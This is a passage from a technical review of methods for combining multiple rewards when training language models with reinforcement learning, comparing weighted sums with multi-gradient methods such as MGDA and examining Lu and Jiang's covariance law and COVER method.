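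Hu and colleagues disagree in part. In their experiments on a real dataset, specialised methods found some balanced solutions that weighted sums missed. The two findings are compatible because a weighted sum can do as well as specialised methods on average across tasks and still be unable to reach certain points on the Pareto front. This limitation matters only if someone wants the trade-offs at those points.

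### Nine methods on the same rewards

The latest version of Lu and Jiang's paper contains the broadest comparison on language models so far. They trained policies with nine methods of combining objectives, five that work on the rewards and four that they classify as working on the gradients.

| Method | How it combines the objectives |
|---|---|
| Linear | Fixed, equal weights on the rewards |
| Lagrangian | Maximises one reward, with minimum targets for the others |
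| Smooth Tchebycheff | Gives more weight to rewards far below their best value so far |
| PAMA | Solves a minimum-norm problem on the rewards |
| Dynamic | Adjusts the reward weights during training |
| MGDA | Takes the shortest weighted average of the gradients |
| GradNorm | Balances gradient lengths against each objective's progress |
| Nash-MTL | Weights each gradient in inverse proportion to its objective's rate of improvement |
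| FAMO | Adjusts the weights according to how much each loss has just changed |

The study covers six datasets (two for mathematics and one each for instruction following, programming, safety and summarising) and nine models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Not every method was tested on every combination of dataset and model. The full comparison uses MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with three small models and three rewards. The accuracy reward is 1 if the final answer is correct. The clarity reward is 1 if the response marks a final answer and shows some sign of numbered or sequenced steps. The conciseness reward is 1 if the response is shorter than the average length of all responses sampled so far in training.

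These are simple rules, not sub-reward models. Lu and Jiang chose them because the errors of learned models would have added noise. The only learned reward in the study is a toxicity classifier for the safety dataset. It rated the starting model's responses 0.999 out of 1, so training had no room to improve harmlessness. The "helpfulness" reward on that dataset is a word count capped at 120.

Lu and Jiang count an objective as suffering interference if it falls from its peak by more than the noise in its curve and by more than 15 per cent of its range while another objective improves. They set the 15 per cent threshold after seeing that accuracy-only runs lost at most 11 per cent, while the joint runs used for comparison lost 23 to 45 per cent.

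By this definition, 19 of 30 runs showed interference. The runs tested the nine methods and Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, on each of three models. Accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of the 19 runs used one of two Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters. On the third model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only Linear showed interference, and most of the other methods improved all three rewards. When Lu and Jiang repeated the comparison with GRPO, which clips its updates, 21 of 30 runs showed interference, with a similar pattern across models.

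Plain MGDA's accuracy fell the most from its peak. On the Qwen2.5 base model it dropped by 0.42, compared with 0.14 for Linear. This was a single run, and MGDA trained without the small penalty for drifting that most of the other methods had.

Lu and Jiang also trained the base model on one reward at a time to check that the rewards were interfering with one another and that accuracy wasn't just unstable. The table shows averages over three runs. Before training, accuracy was 0.020 and the average response had 989 tokens.

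| Rewards | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Clarity | Conciseness | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
| Clarity alone | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.948 | 0.007 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness alone | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |

Accuracy ended 0.176 lower with three rewards than with one, so most of the fall comes from training on them together. But the equal-weights policy had a higher total across the three scores, which is what it was trained to maximise, at 2.32 compared with 2.03 for the accuracy-only policy. The loss of accuracy is therefore as much an objection to the choice of weights as to weighted sums.

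The conciseness reward makes this worse. Responses have to be shorter than an average that itself falls as they shorten, so the pressure to shorten never stops. Most of the losses in the study came with shorter responses. On the programming dataset, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. Summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054. Among the larger models, Qwen3-8B-Base improved on everything, and its responses still had about 650 tokens at the end, while those of four others had shrunk to about 100. Much of what the study measures is probably the effect of one aggressive length reward competing with everything else.

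### Tuned weights against MGDA

On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, Lu and Jiang also tried weighted sums with unequal weights. They didn't compare these runs with MGDA, but they report the scores needed to do so. The weights apply, in order, to the rewards for helpfulness (word count, capped at 150), the share of instructions followed, and conciseness.

| Training | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Conciseness |
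|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| Weighted sum, 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.954 | 0.626 | 0.923 |
| Weighted sum, 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 |
| FAMO | 0.998 | 0.485 | 0.987 |
| GradNorm | 0.921 | 0.675 | 0.772 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.961 |

MGDA scores higher on helpfulness than a weighted sum with equal weights, but follows fewer instructions. With weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20, the weighted sum is within 0.01 of MGDA on helpfulness and conciseness and follows 7 percentage points more of the instructions. The conciseness scores are only roughly comparable, since each run's responses are compared with that run's own average length. This is one small model and one dataset, but it matches the supervised-learning result that the multi-gradient method's apparent advantage goes away once someone tunes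 the weights.

### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang offer an explanation of when a combined reward makes one of its parts worse. Let s(x, y) be the combined score, and consider a training step that raises the expected score while paying a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy p. The best such step has the same form as the exact solution for the full objective:

p⁺(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · exp(η s(x, y)),

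where η is the step size. When η is small, the exponential is about 1 + η s(x, y). Dividing by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one, gives

p⁺(y | x) ≈ p(y | x) · [1 + η (s(x, y) − s̄(x))],

where s̄(x) is the average score for the prompt. A response gains probability if its score is above average. Multiplying both sides by rᵢ(x, y), adding up over the responses and averaging over prompts gives the change in objective i:

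change in Jᵢ ≈ η · Cov(rᵢ, s).

The covariance is between responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. An objective improves if the responses that score well overall also tend to score well on that objective. For a weighted sum,

Cov(rᵢ, s) = wᵢ Var(rᵢ) + the sum of wⱼ Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ) over the other rewards.

The variance term is never negative, so an objective gets worse only when its covariances with the others are negative enough to outweigh that term. A reward that hardly varies between responses is most at risk of getting worse. For example, if two equally weighted rewards have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5 and a correlation of −0.5, the covariance of the less variable reward with the weighted sum is 0.5 × (0.01 − 0.025) = −0.0075, so that reward will fall.

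Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a policy that has only two responses to choose from. Suppose one is a long, untidy solution with the right answer, which scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for clarity and conciseness. The other is short, tidy and wrong, and scores 0, 1 and 1. With equal weights the totals are ⅓ and ⅔. If p is the probability of the wrong response, the covariance of accuracy with the total is

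p(1 − p) × (1 − 0) × (⅓ − ⅔).

At p = 0.5 this is about −0.083. With η = 0.3, the law predicts that accuracy will fall by 0.025 in one step, from 0.5 to 0.475. Each step adds 0.1 to the log-odds of the wrong response, so after 30 steps the policy gives it 95 per cent of the time. MGDA would leave the policy unchanged here, because with only two responses, any gain in accuracy lowers clarity and conciseness. Accuracy would stay at 0.5, but the other two rewards would not improve.

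The law also shows that MGDA trains on a weighted sum, with weights that it recomputes at every step. In this idealised update, covariances between rewards replace inner products between gradients, so the shortest weighted average of the gradients becomes the weighted sum of the rewards with the smallest variance.

### Where the law falls short

The law works fairly well on IFEval. Helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total on 42 per cent of the training prompts, far more than the other rewards, and its score ended slightly lower than it started. On MATH-500, however, fewer than 1 per cent of prompts had a negative covariance for any reward, and accuracy fell by 0.14 from its peak. The programming dataset also had almost no negative covariances, and its pass rate fell from the start.

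Lu and Jiang attribute this to the law being local, meaning that it describes one step and not where training ends up. That can't be the whole explanation, because if the covariance is positive at every step and the steps are small, the objective rises at every step and can't end lower than it started. Something else in the derivation must fail. The steps may be too large, the network's actual updates may differ from the idealised one, or performance on the test problems may change differently from performance on the training prompts.

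Lu and Jiang also measured the cosines between the gradients in three models and found them mostly positive or near zero, with no persistent conflict. When no two gradients conflict, PCGrad takes the same step as an equally weighted sum, so it would have changed little here. The interference in these runs doesn't seem to come from conflicting gradients, the problem that multi-gradient methods were designed to solve.

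Lu and Jiang use a second theorem to explain why the outcome depends so much on the model. It gives conditions for the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which says that the gradient can be small only near the best attainable value. The inequality is useful only if a constant, μ, is positive, and

μ = (1 / 2B) · [p* / (1 − p*) · s* · γ − 2B σ_max].

Here p* is the policy's probability of the best response, s* is that response's score, B is a bound on all scores, and σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest singular values of the matrix that relates parameters to logits. γ is at most √2 · σ_min · ε√L, where L is the length of the response in tokens.

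The theorem's assumptions make μ negative. One of them is that no token has a probability above 1 − ε. The best response then has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^L, so p*/(1 − p*) can't exceed 1/(Lε). The positive term in the bracket is therefore at most √2 · B σ_min/√L, which is always smaller than the 2B σ_max subtracted from it. With a negative μ, the inequality is true of any function, so it explains nothing. It is still unclear why Qwen3 models avoid most of the interference. They may already produce short correct solutions often enough for training to find them.

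### COVER: raising the weight of a neglected reward

COVER uses the covariance to decide when to raise a reward's weight. The developer sets a target covariance for each reward. After every update, COVER measures the covariance between each reward and the advantages used in training, averages it over the batch, and smooths it over time. If the smoothed value is below the target, COVER multiplies the reward's weight by e raised to a small multiple of the shortfall. Otherwise it leaves the weight unchanged, so the reward's share of the total weight falls if other weights rise. COVER needs no extra backward passes because it uses values that training has already computed.

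The table shows the effect of different accuracy targets on the Qwen2.5 base model, averaged over three runs.

| Accuracy target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Linear) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 |
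| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 |

The highest target helped most, though it somewhat reduced conciseness. But with targets of 0.20 or higher, the covariance never reached its target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. That makes it more like a schedule that moves three quarters of the weight onto accuracy than a controller. The obvious comparison is a weighted sum with a fixed 74 per cent on accuracy, which Lu and Jiang don't report for this dataset.

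Lu and Jiang do report something similar for IFEval, where they fixed the weights at COVER's own averages. The model trained with COVER followed 71.4 per cent of the instructions, compared with 67.6 per cent for the model trained with fixed weights, but the fixed-weight model scored higher on helpfulness, 0.764 to 0.729. They take this as a sign that the timing of the weight changes matters. It may, but the differences are small for three runs.

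COVER looks better in single runs than in repeated ones. In the main comparison, a single COVER run on the Qwen2.5 base model lost only 0.04 from its peak accuracy. In a separate comparison over three runs, COVER lost 0.157 on average and Linear lost 0.141.

COVER's other results are mixed. It reduced the fall in the programming pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, but conciseness dropped from 0.864 to 0.720. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where the rewards already improve together, it finished above Linear or within 0.02 of it on every reward. It didn't stop the collapse in summary coverage, which fell by nearly half in the first ten steps, long before the weights had changed much. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.299 to 0.449, but a target of 0.40, the best setting for the small model, made the early fall worse. Lu and Jiang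 acknowledge that COVER protects one objective at the expense of another and so isn't a Pareto improvement.

### Why the studies disagree

GAPO beat every method in its comparison, and MGDA-Decoupled came first for both models that Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained. But in Lu and Jiang's study, the multi-gradient methods mostly did no better than the other methods.

| | GAPO | MGDA-Decoupled | Nine-method study |
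|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the main comparison | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2b-it, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters |
| Rewards | Learned models of helpfulness and harm | GPT-4's ratings on four dimensions | Mostly simple rules |
| Training | PPO | DPO | REINFORCE++, GRPO |
| Weighted sum for comparison | None for GAPO itself | Equal weights | Equal weights, with others on one dataset |

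The papers disagree less than they seem to, because the nine methods tested included plain MGDA but not GAPO or MGDA-Decoupled. Both of the favourable papers argue that plain MGDA is flawed because it follows the smallest gradient. The rewards on MATH-500 would expose this flaw. The clarity reward soon gets close to 1, after which its gradient is probably small and noisy, and MGDA would then give it most of the weight. An optimiser such as Adam would turn that noise into full-sized updates. Nobody has checked this, but it would explain why MGDA lost so much more accuracy than Linear.

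The rewards also differ in that a learned harmlessness model gives graded scores and its gradient rarely disappears, whereas rules that return 0 or 1 give no gradient once every response to a prompt passes. Methods that normalise or compare gradients should work better with graded scores, which is a reason to expect GAPO's results to be closer to what a developer with sub-reward models would see. However, GAPO's main scores come from the reward models used to train it, whereas a rule that checks a mathematical answer is hard to exploit. Lu and Jiang also tracked scores throughout training, which can show a fall from an earlier peak that a comparison of finished policies would miss.

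The results probably depend most on the choice of baseline. GAPO was not compared with a fixed, equally weighted sum, MGDA-Decoupled beat one by only about a point, and RACO had an extra setting to tune. Lu and Jiang's setup may instead have put MGDA at a disadvantage. They gave COVER several possible targets and ran MGDA with the same learning rate as everything else, although MGDA's combined gradient can be much shorter than a weighted sum's.

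A convincing test would train on learned sub-reward models, tune the weights of the sum as carefully as the settings of the multi-gradient method, repeat every run with several seeds, and score the results with a measure other than the training rewards. None of these studies does all four. The evidence supports normalising gradients or rewards whose scales differ, but gives little reason to expect any further benefit from searching for a common direction.

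### Splitting a reward by skill

Splitting a reward can still help without a multi-gradient method. In *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as an agent that completes tasks over many turns. They divided the reward by skill, such as planning a route or recognising a hazard, rather than by the qualities of a single response.

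After each attempt, the policy grades itself from 1 to 5 on every skill and names the turn that decided how that skill went. If the attempt earned a reward of R and the grade for skill k is gₖ, that skill's share is

R · (gₖ − 1) / Σ (gⱼ − 1).

The shares always add up to R, so the policy can't raise its own reward by grading generously. Training then subtracts the group's average share for each skill, multiplies by a fixed weight, and concentrates the result on tokens near the deciding turn. It adds the results together and runs one backward pass, so this is a weighted sum that never computes a separate gradient for each skill.

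| Task | Average turns | Gain over ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 38 | 11.5 points |
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes) | 10 | 9.8 points |
| DeepResearch (long research reports) | 8 | Within noise |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several searches) | 5 | Within noise |

The gains were largest where attempts most often scored above the group's average on one skill and below it on another. When skill scores rose and fell together, splitting the reward added almost nothing. AMRP's small gains on ArmoRM's correlated scores fit this pattern.

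Four tasks are too few to distinguish this explanation from others, since ScienceWorld is also by far the longest task. The method also lets the agent retry failed attempts and learn from the retries, which ordinary GRPO doesn't, so the gains in the table aren't due to the split alone. The confidence intervals, 9.8 to 13.3 points for ScienceWorld and 7.0 to 12.8 for FrozenLake, account for the choice of test cases but not for variation between training runs.

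Any benefit from the split can only come from the unequal weights and the deciding turns. If all the skills had equal weights and every token got the same credit, the shares would add up to R and the update would be the ordinary one, apart from its scale. If an attempt earns nothing, every share is zero, even if the grades identify which skill failed.

The deciding turns are also the hardest part to carry over to a split reward model. Terzolo and colleagues advise choosing skills from different stages of a task, because graders otherwise tend to name the same turn for all of them. Planning a search and checking an answer happen at different times, but helpfulness and harmlessness are usually both properties of the whole response.
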